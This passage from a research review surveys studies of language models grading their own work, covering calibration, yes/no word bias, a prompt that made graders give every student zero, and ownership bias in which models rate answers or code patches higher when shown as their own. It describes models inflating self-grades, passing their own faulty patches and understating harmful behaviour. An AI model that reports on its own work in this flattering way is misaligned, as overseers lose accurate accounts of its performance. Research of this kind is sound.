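The slope measures how quickly overconfidence rises as the questions get harder. If a model's guesses are close to the best possible ones, a slope of 1 means that its confidence doesn't change with difficulty, and a slope of 0 means that its confidence falls as fast as its chance of being right. Claude Haiku 3 had a slope of almost exactly 1 and an average confidence of 79.8%, so it was nearly the same as the model that always says 80%. The five models sold as reasoning models had an average slope of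 0.168, compared with 0.732 for the other six. GPT-o3 had almost no bias on average but was still somewhat too confident on hard questions relative to easy ones.

Michael and colleagues attribute the effect to noise in confidence rather than to vanity or modesty. Difficulty directly lowers accuracy, but confidence is only a noisy signal of accuracy and changes less. Average confidence therefore tends to be above accuracy on hard tests and below it on easy ones.

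Their data cleaning may have affected the size of the bias. They kept only the questions for which every model returned a usable response, which left 86 of the 230 logic problems. They also dropped 54 responses in which a model hedged with phrases such as "maybe", and those responses may have been among the model's least confident.

The hard-easy effect also fits Opus 5's results in *AgentTime*, where the model underrated nearly perfect programs and greatly overrated one that failed. A model whose self-scores varied too little with program quality would make the same errors, so the results don't show that Opus 5 is generally self-critical. A better test would compare its self-scores with Sol's on programs of similar quality.

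### Other models or human experts as the reference

Deflation can also appear or disappear depending on the reference used. The clearest example is *Understanding LLM Evaluator Behavior* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a study from the payments company Visa. Five models each wrote short texts describing five levels of merchant risk, from very low to very high, with three example types of business for each level. The texts had to cover topics such as fraud, refunds and disputed charges.

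Each model then scored all five sets, including its own. Wang and colleagues asked each model to act as an expert in payments risk and give marks out of 10 for accuracy, quality of explanation, consistency, completeness and practical use. Twenty-six people from the payments industry scored the same texts on the same criteria, without knowing which model had written them. The table uses the scores the models gave when they could see which model wrote each text. The peers' averages and Perplexity Sonar's gap from the experts were calculated by subtraction from the published figures.

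| Model | Own score | Peers' average | Experts' average | Own minus peers | Own minus experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 8.80 | 9.13 | 8.81 | −0.33 | −0.01 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 9.08 | 9.39 | 8.88 | −0.31 | +0.20 |
| Perplexity Sonar | 8.52 | 8.31 | 7.73 | +0.21 | +0.79 |
| Grok 4 | 9.08 | 8.37 | 8.05 | +0.71 | +1.03 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 9.34 | 8.57 | 8.20 | +0.77 | +1.14 |

GPT-5.1's scores for its own texts are lower than the other models' scores but almost exactly match the experts'. The other models scored those texts 0.32 points higher than the experts did. Claude Sonnet 4.5's self-scores also appear deflated when compared with other models' scores, but they are slightly inflated when compared with the experts'. Wang and colleagues conclude that the two models' low self-scores are realistic rather than unduly harsh.

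A comparison between models cannot detect an error they all share, as with the essay graders in Sunkavalli's study. The judges' differences from their peers also add up to zero for any one text, so if one judge looks generous, another must look harsh. Peer comparisons can still help separate self-specific bias from general severity, but they don't measure inflation as such.

The experts' scores for Claude's texts had a standard deviation of 0.76, which gives the average of 26 people a margin of error of about ±0.3. Claude's gap of +0.20 could therefore easily be zero, but the gaps of more than a point for Grok 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro are too large for this uncertainty to explain.

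When Wang and colleagues replaced the models' names with labels such as "Expert 1", every model's self-score stayed on the same side of its peers' average, though the gaps shrank by about a quarter on average. GPT-5.1's gap went from −0.33 to −0.30, for example, and Gemini 2.5 Pro's from +0.77 to +0.56.

The main weakness is that each model graded only one set of its own texts. Wang and colleagues report averages over ten scoring passes, which they describe as independent. But their prompt outline has the judge carry out all ten passes and report the average, so a single response may have produced all ten. Even independent passes could reveal bias only across runs, not across questions.

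Expert opinion can be wrong too. Wang and colleagues also compared each model's risk levels with four years of payment data. Claude Sonnet 4.5 again came first, with a rank correlation of 0.77, but GPT-5.1, which the experts had placed second, came fourth with 0.56. Each correlation uses only about 15 types of business, so the difference could be due to chance.

### Low ratings that are not modest

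*Measuring Self-Rating Bias in LLM-Generated Survey Data*, which found an average self-rating error of −0.23, illustrates a different problem. Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote responses meant to express a particular rating from 1 to 5, such as how satisfied a customer was. It then rated each text on a scale labelled from very negative to very positive. The study measured the error against the intended rating.

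A low rating here means that the text came across as less positive than intended, not that the model thought it had written a bad response. The shift was largest, at −0.66, for texts with an intended rating of 2, which the model often read as even more negative. It was close to zero at both ends of the scale.

The texts may have missed their intended ratings. GPT-4o rated the same 345 texts 0.15 points below the intended rating and gave the same rating as Claude on 86% of them. That leaves only about 0.08 points that might be specific to Claude rating its own writing. Claude also misjudged 9 of 69 texts by humans, and rated 8 of those 9 too low. The study suggests that the randomness settings could be responsible, since Claude wrote with random sampling on and rated with it off, but did not test this.

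A low self-report is modest only if a high number would make the model look good. Suppose a model gives harmful advice in 5% of conversations and estimates the rate at 1%. This underestimate makes the model look safer than it is.

Models can also underrate themselves. In the main experiments of *AgentTime*, 83% of GPT-5.6 Sol's forecasts of its own running time were too high, and on average they were about three times the actual time. Sol therefore underrated its speed, although it overrated the programs it wrote. A general bias in its own favour would not explain both errors. Results on self-reported behaviour therefore shouldn't be pooled with grades of correctness unless it is clear which direction is flattering.

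### How close models come to passing or failing everything

The evidence for strong inflation is good. It covers several kinds of work and includes objective references, such as hidden tests. The largest inflation, about 73 points, is in *Vision Language Models are Biased*.

It is rarer for a model to pass every answer, though Claude Sonnet 4 came close in *Hard2Verify*. The small models in *Grad Detect* rejected roughly a fifth of their answers but were poor at choosing which ones to reject.

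There seems to be no published case of the opposite extreme, a released model that fails all or nearly all of its own answers. The underrating in *AgentTime* is far milder, since a program that Opus 5 scores at 86 out of 100 would pass under almost any cutoff. Mass failure is easier to find when models grade other people's work, as Nova Lite did with Sunkavalli's student essays. Training can also make a verifier collapse, so that it gives every answer the same verdict, but this is not evidence about how released models grade themselves.

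A low pass rate alone would not show that a model fails all its answers, including the right ones. A model that gets 5% of a very hard test right and passes 5% of its answers may be grading perfectly. A study would need to include a good number of the model's right answers and find that the model passes almost none of them.

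## The view that the bias is a general grading habit

A model that passes nearly all of its own answers may pass nearly all answers, whoever wrote them. On this view, the bias is a general grading habit and has little to do with whether the model wrote the answer.

The case for this view is strongest for extreme graders. A grader that passes every answer, right or wrong, isn't responding to what the answer contains, so there is little reason to think it is responding to who wrote it. Many self-grading prompts don't name the author. Models also differ greatly in how severely they grade work that isn't theirs, as Sunkavalli's twelve essay graders did. If those differences carry over to a model's own answers, some models will inflate and others will deflate even if none of them treats its own work differently. Claude Sonnet 4's leniency towards every author in *Hard2Verify* fits this account.

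At least three habits could produce the bias. A model may be biased toward a particular word, so that it tends to answer "yes" to any question, including "Is this answer correct?" It may base its grade on the evidence but use a standard that is too lax or too strict. Or its scores may fall closer to the middle of the scale than the quality of the work warrants.

Compression, the least obvious of these, pulls scores toward a middle value. Suppose a grader gives work of quality q the score m + k(q − m), where m is the middle value and k is below 1. If m is 60 and k is 0.5, work worth 20 gets 40 and work worth 90 gets 75. If k is 0, all work gets 60. A weak model that grades this way will inflate its own scores and a strong one will deflate them, though both apply the same rule to all the work they grade.

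The three habits predict different results in two simple tests.

| Habit | Ask "Is this answer wrong?" instead of "Is it correct?" | Grade weak and strong work |
|---|---|---|
| Preference for "yes" | Inflation turns into deflation | "Yes" is common for both |
| Lax criterion | Inflation remains | Errors are mostly too generous for both |
| Compression | The pattern remains | Weak work scores too high, strong work too low |

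### A preference for "yes" or "no"

*Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (Hasan, Greff and Grissom, 2026) tests 29 models with reversed questions. Its 14,320 prompts are short logic questions about words such as "probably" and "might". One prompt states that Savir is probably going to be at the party and asks whether it is true that he might be there. The correct answer is "yes". If the prompt asks whether it is false, the logic is the same but the correct answer is "no". In other prompts, the conclusion doesn't follow, so the correct answers are swapped.

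The study measures bias as accuracy when "yes" is correct minus accuracy when "no" is correct. A model that always says "yes" scores +1, one that always says "no" scores −1, and a coin toss scores 0. If every response is a yes or a no, this equals H + F − 1, which is twice a grader's signed bias when half the answers are right.

Fifteen of the models leaned towards "yes" and fourteen towards "no". The accuracy figures below are for valid conclusions only.

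| Model | Yes/no bias | Accuracy when "yes" is correct | Accuracy when "no" is correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B | +0.84 | 99.7% | 16.0% |
| Gemma 3 1B | +0.74 | 96.7% | 16.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | +0.10 | 99.4% | 63.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | −0.25 | 89.2% | 76.2% |
| Granite 3.2 8B | −0.60 | 40.6% | 86.3% |
| Gemma 4 E2B | −0.66 | 45.0% | 79.7% |

A lax criterion for accepting conclusions would make both accuracies high, and a strict one would make both low. But the models at the top and bottom of the table do well on one wording and badly on the other, which suggests a preference for the word itself. The direction of the bias also varies among models from the same developer. From smallest to largest, the six Qwen3 models had biases of +0.84, +0.53, −0.57, +0.28, −0.39 and −0.17.

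Small changes in wording can also reverse a model's lean toward "yes" or "no". "Is it incorrect that…?" and "Is it not correct that…?" have the same correct answer in the study, but Claude Sonnet 4.6 said "yes" to 23.5% of the first and 84.5% of the second. For Claude Opus 4.7, the figures were 10.0% and 66.4%. Hasan and colleagues note that people often use "is it not" to invite agreement, so some of these answers may reflect a reasonable reading of an ambiguous question. Either way, a "yes" rate measured with one prompt may not hold for another.

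The evidence for a word preference is stronger for small models than for large ones. The answer key treats a conclusion that doesn't follow as false, but such a conclusion can still be true. A careful model might therefore answer "no" when asked whether the conclusion is false, and the key would mark this as an error. On plainly worded questions, Opus 4.7 was right about 89% of valid conclusions and 87% of invalid ones, so it showed almost no bias. Its overall bias came mostly from reversed questions about invalid conclusions, where it scored 25%.

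None of this was self-grading, and the models answered immediately, with step-by-step reasoning turned off wherever possible. The closest match in self-grading comes from the small models in *Grad Detect*. Their high pass rate could reflect either a preference for "yes" or a lax criterion, and asking them whether their answers were wrong would help to tell which.

### Separating the criterion from sensitivity

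*LLMs as Signal Detectors* (Cacioli, 2026) tested whether temperature shifts a model's criterion without changing its sensitivity. Three open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters each answered 8,000 factual questions at seven temperatures from 0.1 to 2.0, for a total of 168,000 answers.

As evidence that an answer was right, Cacioli used the average log-probability of its tokens, which reflects how much probability the model assigned to its own text. Cacioli measured sensitivity with AUROC and with a variant of d′ that allows this average to have different spreads for right and wrong answers, and estimated the criterion separately. In every condition, the average varied more for right answers than for wrong ones.

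Raising the temperature from the lowest to the highest setting increased AUROC by 0.071 to 0.146, depending on the model and question set. It also made the criterion less lax, raising it from as low as −2.88 to as high as about −1.40. But the models' answers got worse. One model's accuracy on trivia fell from 59.2% to 33.6%.

The higher sensitivity therefore doesn't mean that the models knew more. In an experiment with people, a researcher can change the rewards for saying "yes" while showing the same stimulus. But raising a model's temperature changes the answers it writes and spreads out their probabilities, so what is being judged changes along with the threshold.

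Two versions of Llama 3 8B give a clearer example of a shift in the criterion. On trivia at a temperature of 1.0, the base model and the version trained to follow instructions were almost equally good at separating right answers from wrong ones (sensitivity of 1.45 and 1.39), but the trained version was laxer (criterion of −2.40, compared with −1.92 for the base model).

Instructions to be liberal or conservative did not produce similarly clean shifts. The conservative prompt made two models decline some questions and slightly reduced their sensitivity, but barely moved the criterion. Servajean and Servajean's prompts about the consequences of mistakes worked better.

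Cacioli's results show that the two quantities can vary independently across models, but they are only indirect evidence about grading because the models did not grade any answers. The criterion describes the probabilities of the text they generated, not how readily they would pass it. Temperature is unlikely to make a model pass or fail nearly everything, since Sunkavalli found that it barely changed average essay scores.

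### A prompt that makes graders give everyone zero

*Where LLM Graders Succeed and Break* (Habibullah, Alshoibi and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence that wording alone can cause extreme deflation. In the study, models graded a computer vision exam taken by 570 university students. Two human graders also marked every script, and the average of their totals, about 26 out of 35, was the reference.

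The normal prompt described the model as "a strict but fair teaching assistant". The alternative described it as harsh and added two rules: award the lowest defensible score for any incomplete, faulty or non-standard task, and "Never give partial credit if the task does not run correctly." Everything else stayed the same, including the students' work and the marking guide.

With the harsh prompt, 14 of 17 open models had average errors of at least 8 points. Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-Small-24B gave students an average of 0.00 out of 35, and GLM-4-9B gave 0.56. Other models graded more severely but still distinguished between students.

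| Model | Average error, normal prompt | Average error, harsh prompt | Students given 0 on question 1 | Of those, given marks on question 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 7.31 | 26.04 | 100% | 0% |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 3.66 | 26.03 | 100% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-14B | 3.51 | 24.52 | 94% | 6% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 7.49 | 20.29 | 77% | 65% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 4.32 | 11.55 | 0% | – |
| Qwen3-Coder-480B | 3.14 | 3.78 | 0.2% | 100% (one student) |

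Habibullah and colleagues label a model's behaviour "refusal" when it gives at least 90% of students a total of zero and the totals hardly vary. The first two models got this label for returning scores of zero, not for declining to grade, and the study excluded students whose grading calls failed. GLM-4-9B's results are a "near-refusal" because a few students still received marks.

The increase in error came from the prompt's two rules, not from the word "harsh". When the prompt described a "fair" assistant but kept both rules, Mistral-Small-24B's average error was still 25.05 points. When the prompt kept "harsh" but dropped the rules, the three models in that test stayed within two points of their normal error. The ban on partial credit alone made Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-Small-24B give everyone zero.

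The models were severe partly because the prompt asked for low marks. They also couldn't run the students' code, so they had to guess whether it worked. But the zeros were far harsher than a strict reading of the rules required. For example, both human graders gave one student full marks on question 1, while Qwen2.5-Coder-32B gave a zero even though its written comments awarded items worth 10 of the 12 points. In a hand check of that model's zeros on the question, 20% had comments that gave credit for specific items.

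Grading one item of the marking guide at a time didn't reliably solve the problem. Of four models tested on the first 100 students, only GLM-4-32B returned to a moderate error, and Llama-3.1-8B still gave every student zero.

On a second exam, with 1,038 students and about 65 points available, the same prompt made ten models worse and seven better. Llama-3.1-8B again gave every student zero, but Mistral-Small-24B gave zero to only 32%. The seven that improved had been marking too generously. Qwen3-Coder-30B-A3B, for example, overmarked by 10.4 points with the normal prompt and undermarked by 1.6 with the harsh one, because the prompt's harshness roughly offset the model's generosity.

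Closed models were more stable. On the first exam, the harsh prompt moved Claude Opus 5's bias from −3.2 to −5.0 points and GPT-5.5's from −1.7 to −4.3, and both models gave almost no totals of zero. The bias of Google's cheaper Flash-Lite moved much further on the second exam, in both directions. It was +6.0 with the normal prompt, −7.8 with the harsh prompt and +17.8 with one that asked for leniency.

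Students wrote all of this work, so a preference for or against a model's own answers could not have caused the zeros. The result required an explicit rule against giving credit, and it does not show that models grade themselves this harshly. But a study that reports near-total deflation should first rule out the prompt as the cause.

### Generous to themselves and to everyone else

Alexander (2026), in *Iterated creation, grading, and revision of data science projects by language models*, tested the habit view more directly by having seven models grade both their own work and each other's. Each model wrote data science projects. A project consisted of code that obtained and analysed a dataset, and a short paper on the results. The graders received the files, a report on whether the code ran, and a marking guide with 26 items. All seven models also graded the final versions.

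On average, models graded their own final projects about 9 percentage points above the other six graders' average. That figure hides a wide spread.

| Model | Other graders' average for its work | Own grade minus that average (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 45% | +37 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 71% | +23 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 86% | +8 |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 36% | +4 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 86% | −1 |
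| GPT-6 Sol | 93% | −3 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 94% | −7 |

Haiku and Gemini account for almost all of the average gap, because the other five gaps nearly cancel out. Alexander found that models that were generous or harsh to themselves tended to treat every writer the same way. Across all the work they graded, Haiku and Gemini each gave an average of 78%, while Opus gave 55% and Sol gave 57%.

Haiku seems especially poor at telling good work from bad. The table implies that it gave its own final projects about 82%, close to its average for all work, while the other graders gave them 45%. Many of its first drafts had presented invented data as real, a fault that meant a zero under the marking guide. Opus gave those first drafts an average of 2%, and Haiku gave them 54%. Part of Haiku's apparent self-bias may therefore reflect a failure to notice serious faults, as well as leniency.

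The assignment required a note on the use of AI, and 17 of Gemini's 21 final projects credited a model from Anthropic, while none credited Google. Seeing its own name is therefore unlikely to explain why Gemini graded these projects generously, though a familiar style still could.

Compression only partly fits these results. It would explain why Haiku raised the scores of its weak work and Opus lowered the scores of its strong work, but GLM's projects were the weakest and GLM raised their scores by only 4 points.

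The study has no answer key, and the graders' shared standard may have been too low. When Alexander planted seven faults, one at a time, in a project that had scored well, only one, simulated data, substantially changed the scores. The gaps in the table also include each model's general leniency, so they don't show how much of its self-grade, if any, was specific to its own work.

### Compression in a model's own score

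*COMPLEXIF* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2026), which tests how well models follow instructions, gives a clearer example of compression. Fourteen models responded to 1,471 tasks with requirements such as keeping a certain tone or staying in character. A response passed only if it met every requirement. Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.5 and OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS 120B each judged the same responses.

Xu and colleagues conclude that GPT-OSS 120B pulled scores towards the middle and showed no clear sign of preferring itself. It passed 62.0% of its own responses, 2.8 points more than the average of the other two judges. It exceeded their average by more for two models that OpenAI didn't make, Qwen3.5 4B (3.9 points) and Qwen3 32B (3.0 points). It graded the strongest models below that average, including Opus 4.6 by 3.4 points.

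Their published figures support the first part of that conclusion better than the second. In a straight line fitted to the 13 other models, a 10-point difference between two models shrank to about 7 points when GPT-OSS was the judge. The same line predicts a boost of about 1.1 points for work at GPT-OSS's own level, which leaves about 1.7 points of its 2.8-point boost unexplained. That remainder is larger than any other model's, and GPT-OSS also ranked itself two places higher than the other judges did. Still, 1.7 points is small enough that it could be due to chance.

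Opus 4.6 also judged its own responses, and compression can't explain its scores. It was the most lenient judge for 12 of the 14 models, and it scored itself about 8 points above the average of the other two judges. It scored Claude Sonnet 4.6 above that average by the same amount, but two strong Gemini models by only about 5 points. Most of the difference therefore looks like general leniency, with perhaps a few extra points for itself and the closely related Sonnet 4.6.

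### When only the apparent author changes

The main objection to the habit view is that some grades change when only the apparent author changes. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found that ownership labels changed confidence in this way. A preference for "yes", a fixed criterion or a compressed scale would give identical text the same grade under either label.

Defenders of the habit view can reply that both effects may be present. The error in a self-grade would then be the sum of a general shift and a self-specific one, and evidence for one wouldn't count against the other. The Visa study of merchant-risk texts is consistent with this, since hiding the authors' names shrank the gaps between self-scores and peers' scores without removing them. The remaining gaps could partly reflect general severity, though some models may also have recognised their own style.

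An author label might work by shifting the grader's threshold for passing an answer. Suppose that seeing its own name lowers a grader's threshold by 0.3 standard deviations. A grader that normally passes 50% of wrong answers would then pass about 62%, while one that normally passes 98% would pass about 99%. The same ownership effect is therefore almost invisible in graders that already pass nearly everything. A general grading habit would have to explain most of the inflation in those models, even if they also favour their own work.

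A grader could also treat its own answers differently without knowing who wrote them. In another part of the signal-detection study, Cacioli found that the model assigned much lower probability to randomly chosen wrong answers than to correct ones, with a sensitivity of 1.7 to 3.4. When the wrong answers were the model's own, sensitivity fell to about zero in most conditions, because the model assigned them at least as much probability as the correct answers. A grader that relies on how natural an answer seems would therefore pass more of its own mistakes than of others', even if it applied the same criterion to both. To isolate an effect of authorship, a study needs to hold the text fixed, or at least compare mistakes that are equally plausible to the grader.

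## The view that models favour answers they take to be their own

When researchers keep an answer fixed and change only the signs of who wrote it, many models grade it higher if it appears to be their own. These experiments are the best evidence that ownership itself inflates grades, because the quality and style of the answer stay the same.

### How a model can tell who wrote an answer

A chat model receives a conversation as one continuous text. A format called a chat template uses special markers to divide the text into turns and label each as the user's or the assistant's. Developers train the model to write the assistant's turns. The model has no separate record of what it wrote earlier, so a turn's label is its main evidence of who wrote it.

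The user and assistant labels in a conversation don't always show who wrote the text. A researcher can put any text in the assistant's turn, and the model will usually treat it as its own. If the researcher pastes the model's real answer into the user's turn, it will look to the model like someone else's.

### The same answer in either turn

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues used this to measure what they call ownership bias. They tested a smaller and a larger model from each of three open-weight families on MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark covering 57 subjects. For each question, they placed each of the four options in the assistant's turn or the user's, then asked the model how likely that option was to be correct.

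The researchers measured confidence in three ways: P(True), a percentage written by the model, and the model's choice among seven phrases from "very low" to "very high", converted to numbers. The table shows how many points more confident each model was when the answer was in its own turn. They later ran the same check on GPT-5.2, a closed model.

| Model | P(True) | Percentage | Phrases |
|---|---|---|---|
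| Llama 3.1 8B | +13.4 | +8.1 | +23.7 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | +11.0 | +1.5 | +2.5 |
| Qwen3 4B | +16.4 | +19.5 | +41.6 |
| Qwen3 30B | +7.0 | +35.4 | +46.1 |
| Gemma 3 4B | +31.2 | +12.1 | +27.3 |
| Gemma 3 27B | +15.8 | +32.1 | +19.8 |
| Average of the six | +15.8 | +18.1 | +26.8 |
| GPT-5.2 | +7.6 | +11.2 | +22.2 |

The effect also appears outside multiple choice. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues repeated the test on school mathematics problems, questions about common misconceptions, and MMLU questions without the list of options, and found average effects of 7.5 to 19.6 points. Across the four sets of questions, all 72 comparisons for the open models were positive, though a few were too small to distinguish from zero.

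Sycophancy, the tendency of chat models to agree with their users, would have the opposite effect, since it should make a model more confident in the user's answer. The results show only that ownership had a larger effect than any sycophancy here.

Exactly one of the four options is right, so a model's confidence should average 25% per option. The published totals imply that average P(True) was about 50% when the answer was in the assistant's turn and 34% when it was in the user's, an inflation of 25 and 9 points. For percentages, average confidence was about 79% and 61%, an inflation of 54 and 36 points. Moving the answer to the user's turn therefore removed about two thirds of the inflation in P(True) and one third in percentages, and the rest must have a cause other than ownership.

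### Ownership and instruction tuning

One such cause is instruction tuning, the further training that teaches a base model, which only continues text, to follow requests. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues separated the two effects by also testing the base models, and the tuned models without a chat template. The next table gives the average calibration error on MMLU, in points. This error is the typical gap between confidence and accuracy, in either direction.

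| Version | P(True) | Percentage | Phrases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 9.6 | 39.3 | 34.0 |
| Tuned, no chat template | 27.2 | 54.9 | 45.3 |
| Tuned, answer in assistant's turn | 28.8 | 60.8 | 50.1 |
| Tuned, answer in user's turn | 19.0 | 42.9 | 24.0 |

Tuning alone added 11 to 18 points of error, even though the prompts had no conversation turns to show who wrote the answer. Favouring answers they take to be their own therefore can't be the whole reason that tuned models are overconfident.

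Much of the "ownership" effect in the table may be doubt about other people's answers rather than favouritism towards the model's own. Compared with the version without a template, putting the answer in the assistant's turn added only 2 to 6 points of calibration error, while putting it in the user's turn removed 8 to 21. This evidence is only suggestive because calibration error isn't the same as confidence and the prompts differed in other ways.

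The experiment has two limitations. For the percentages and phrases, the question also changed from "the answer" to "your answer", so some of the difference may come from the wording. And the researchers put all four options in the assistant's turn, including ones the model would never have chosen.

That second point matters because it can be reasonable for a model to trust an answer more when it learns that the answer is its own. Suppose a model gets 70% of four-option questions right. If it chose option B, B is much more likely to be right than an option picked at random. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues suggest that models reason in roughly this way, assuming that they wouldn't have given an answer without being confident in it. In the experiment this assumption was often false, so the effect may differ in size for answers that a model really gave.

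Models also change their first answer less often when they can see it. In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*, Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) asked Google's Gemma 3 12B to choose between two latitudes for a city, gave it advice from an imaginary second model, and let it choose again. It changed its answer 13.1% of the time when its first answer was visible and 32.5% when it was hidden. This fits the ownership view, but a model that can't see its first answer might also pick a different one by chance.

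### Code the model has just written

In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) had models write patches for reported software bugs and rate, on a ten-point scale, how likely each patch was to be correct. The software's own tests then showed whether each patch worked. The researchers chose bugs that a weaker model had failed to fix, so that there would be plausible mistakes to catch.

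A model could rate its patch in three settings. In the baseline, the patch appeared in the user's turn of a new conversation. In the second, it appeared in an earlier assistant turn. In the third, the model wrote and rated the patch in a single response.

Ratings tended to be higher in the second and third settings than in the baseline, but they were worse at separating working patches from faulty ones. For GPT-5's patches, the chance that a working patch got a higher rating than a faulty one (AUROC) fell from 0.99 in the baseline to 0.92 when the patch was in an earlier turn and 0.89 when GPT-5 rated it in the same response. Ratings rose more for faulty patches than for working ones, which narrowed the gap between them. This needn't mean that the model's bias was stronger for faulty patches, because working patches had less room to rise if their ratings were already high.

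This experiment avoids a common problem in self-grading studies, where a grader may pass a faulty answer because it shares the writer's blind spot. GPT-5 was both writer and grader in all three settings, and it separated good patches from bad ones almost perfectly in the baseline. A shared blind spot therefore can't explain why it did worse when the same kind of patch was presented as its own work.

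Placing a patch in the assistant's turn had much less effect when another model had written it. When Claude Sonnet 4 rated GPT-5's patches, its AUROC was 0.99 even with the patch in its own turn. That compares two different graders, but Khullar and colleagues also tested many pairs of writers and graders, and the increases occurred mainly when a model graded its own work.

In a direct test, merely telling a model who wrote the code made little difference to its ratings of security risk. Each model's average rating usually stayed within half a point out of ten whether the prompt attributed the code to that model, to another model or to nobody. The same is likely true of correctness ratings, but this has not been shown.

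The two main studies seem to conflict on whether placing an answer in a model's own turn is enough to make the model favour it. In the MMLU experiment, models became more confident in any option placed in their own turn. In the coding experiment, the bias usually appeared only when the model had also written the text. One possible explanation is that a single letter such as "B" has no style to suggest another author, whereas a long patch by another model may look too unfamiliar for the model to take it as its own. No experiment has tested this directly.

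### Labels on work without a style

Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, removed the influence of writing style by having models select sentences rather than write them. Ten models each chose 20 story elements, such as events and characters, from a fixed list of 200 sentences, and repeated the task 30 times. The same models then scored the selections from 1 to 7 for qualities such as originality and coherence. Because there was no answer key, the results show how scores change but not whether they are too high.

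Without labels, seven of the ten models scored their own selections higher on average than other models' selections. Chae and colleagues adjusted for the quality of each model's selections and how strictly each judge scored, and left out two judges that gave nearly everything the same scores. After these changes, the average advantage was 0.003 points.

The researchers then labelled selections of similar quality as "your own selection" or as the work of "another language model", sometimes falsely. The "own" label produced scores 0.43 points higher than the "other" label. The true source of the selection had almost no effect.

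Most of that gap came from lower scores for work labelled as another model's. Averaged over the ten judges, the "own" label raised scores by about 0.15 points compared with no label, and the "other" label lowered them by about 0.28. GPT-5.5 didn't raise its scores for work labelled as its own. This supports the hint in the MMLU results, and it matters for inflation because marking other models down doesn't make a model's grades for itself too high.

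The effect was smaller on a more ordinary task. When the judges scored research proposals out of ten, the "own" label raised overall scores by 0.20 points compared with the "other" label. Khullar and colleagues could easily have missed an effect of that size, so their result for stated authorship doesn't contradict this one.

### Recognition and familiarity

Outside these experiments, a model often grades text that has no author label. It could still favour its own work in at least two ways. It might recognise the text as its own, an ability called self-recognition. Or it might prefer text to which it assigns high probability, which usually includes its own. This second mechanism, familiarity, doesn't require any notion of authorship.

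The view that models favour answers they recognise as their own comes largely from Panickssery, Bowman and Feng's 2024 paper *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*. According to *Breaking the Mirror* (2025), they found that leading models could recognise their own outputs and favoured them, that models with better recognition were more biased, and that fine-tuning strengthened both recognition and bias. Their tests used summaries of news articles, a task with no single right answer.

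Later results only partly support this finding. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) repeated the summary experiments with GPT-5 as an independent judge. According to Chae and colleagues, the paper attributes almost 90% of measured self-preference to judges' uncertainty on hard questions.

Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026) ran the most detailed recent test, in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*. Twelve models judged whether outputs met specific requirements, such as a program passing a given test. The researchers divided how often a model wrongly passed its own failed outputs by how often it wrongly passed those of unrelated models. A ratio above 1 means the model was more lenient towards its own outputs.

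GPT-5 wrongly passed 38% of the tests that its own programs failed, but only 1.9% of those that unrelated models' programs failed. Some of this gap may come from GPT-5 repeating its own mistakes, so the gap alone doesn't show that it recognised its code.

Pombal and colleagues tested recognition by asking nine open models to guess whether they had written each output. On programs, the ratio was 1.88 for outputs that the models correctly claimed as their own and 0.72 for those they didn't. On simple writing instructions it was 1.16 and 1.09, and on medical conversations it was 1.01 and 0.78. The results for programs fit the 2024 finding well. But a model may be more inclined to claim a program that it thinks is correct, which would produce the same pattern even if recognition did not cause the leniency.

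Familiarity explains less of the bias than it first seemed to. Pombal and colleagues compared outputs that the judges found about equally probable. Among the most probable quarter of the programs, the ratio was still 1.48. It was only 1.03 for the medical conversations and 0.94 for the writing instructions, so familiarity could account for more of the bias there. Chae and colleagues also argue against familiarity, since their models didn't favour their own selections when these were unlabelled. But every selection used the same prewritten sentences, so the experiment is a weak test of whether models prefer probable text.

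A model's belief about which model it is may also affect how it grades. In *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025), models tended to prefer the name of whichever model they took themselves to be. The study tested associations with names, not grading, and its authors acknowledge that the models may have been playing an assigned role.

### Whether ownership can lower a grade

Some models might also mark down work because it is theirs, which could explain deflation. There is very little evidence that they do this when grading correctness or quality.

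In Pombal and colleagues' medical results, Meta's Llama 4 Maverick may be harder on its own answers than on others'. It wrongly credited 17% of the requirements that its own answers failed, compared with 24% for unrelated models' answers, and the difference remained when the comparison included only models of similar quality. But a vote among five models, including Maverick, decided which requirements an answer had failed. On programs, where tests gave an objective answer, Maverick was more lenient with its own failures than with others' (78% and 58%), so it doesn't seem to be consistently harder on itself.

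In the story experiment, Grok 4.3 and a small Qwen model scored their own unlabelled selections 0.67 and 0.90 points lower than other models' selections. The two models may have been weak at choosing, because most judges gave low scores to the weaker selections. Both models raised their scores when Chae and colleagues labelled work as the model's own.

Two of Chae and colleagues' results show the "own" label lowering scores. Maverick scored selections labelled as its own 0.19 points lower than unlabelled ones, but it marked down work labelled as another model's even more. For research proposals, the "own" label lowered scores for feasibility by 0.12 points while raising scores for novelty and excitement. A judge that rates a proposal as more novel might also rate it as harder to carry out, so the lower feasibility scores don't necessarily reflect modesty.

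The largest falls come from ratings of harm, not correctness. Khullar and colleagues gave ten models essays that the models hadn't written, but presented them as the models' own. Seven of the ten judged the essays more harshly on average than without that framing, and Gemma 3 27B's ratings were harsher by 2.4 points out of ten. But the paper also reports that shifts in a model's favour were more common than shifts against it, so the pattern is unclear. A model that rates an essay as more harmful also isn't necessarily more likely to mark an answer wrong.

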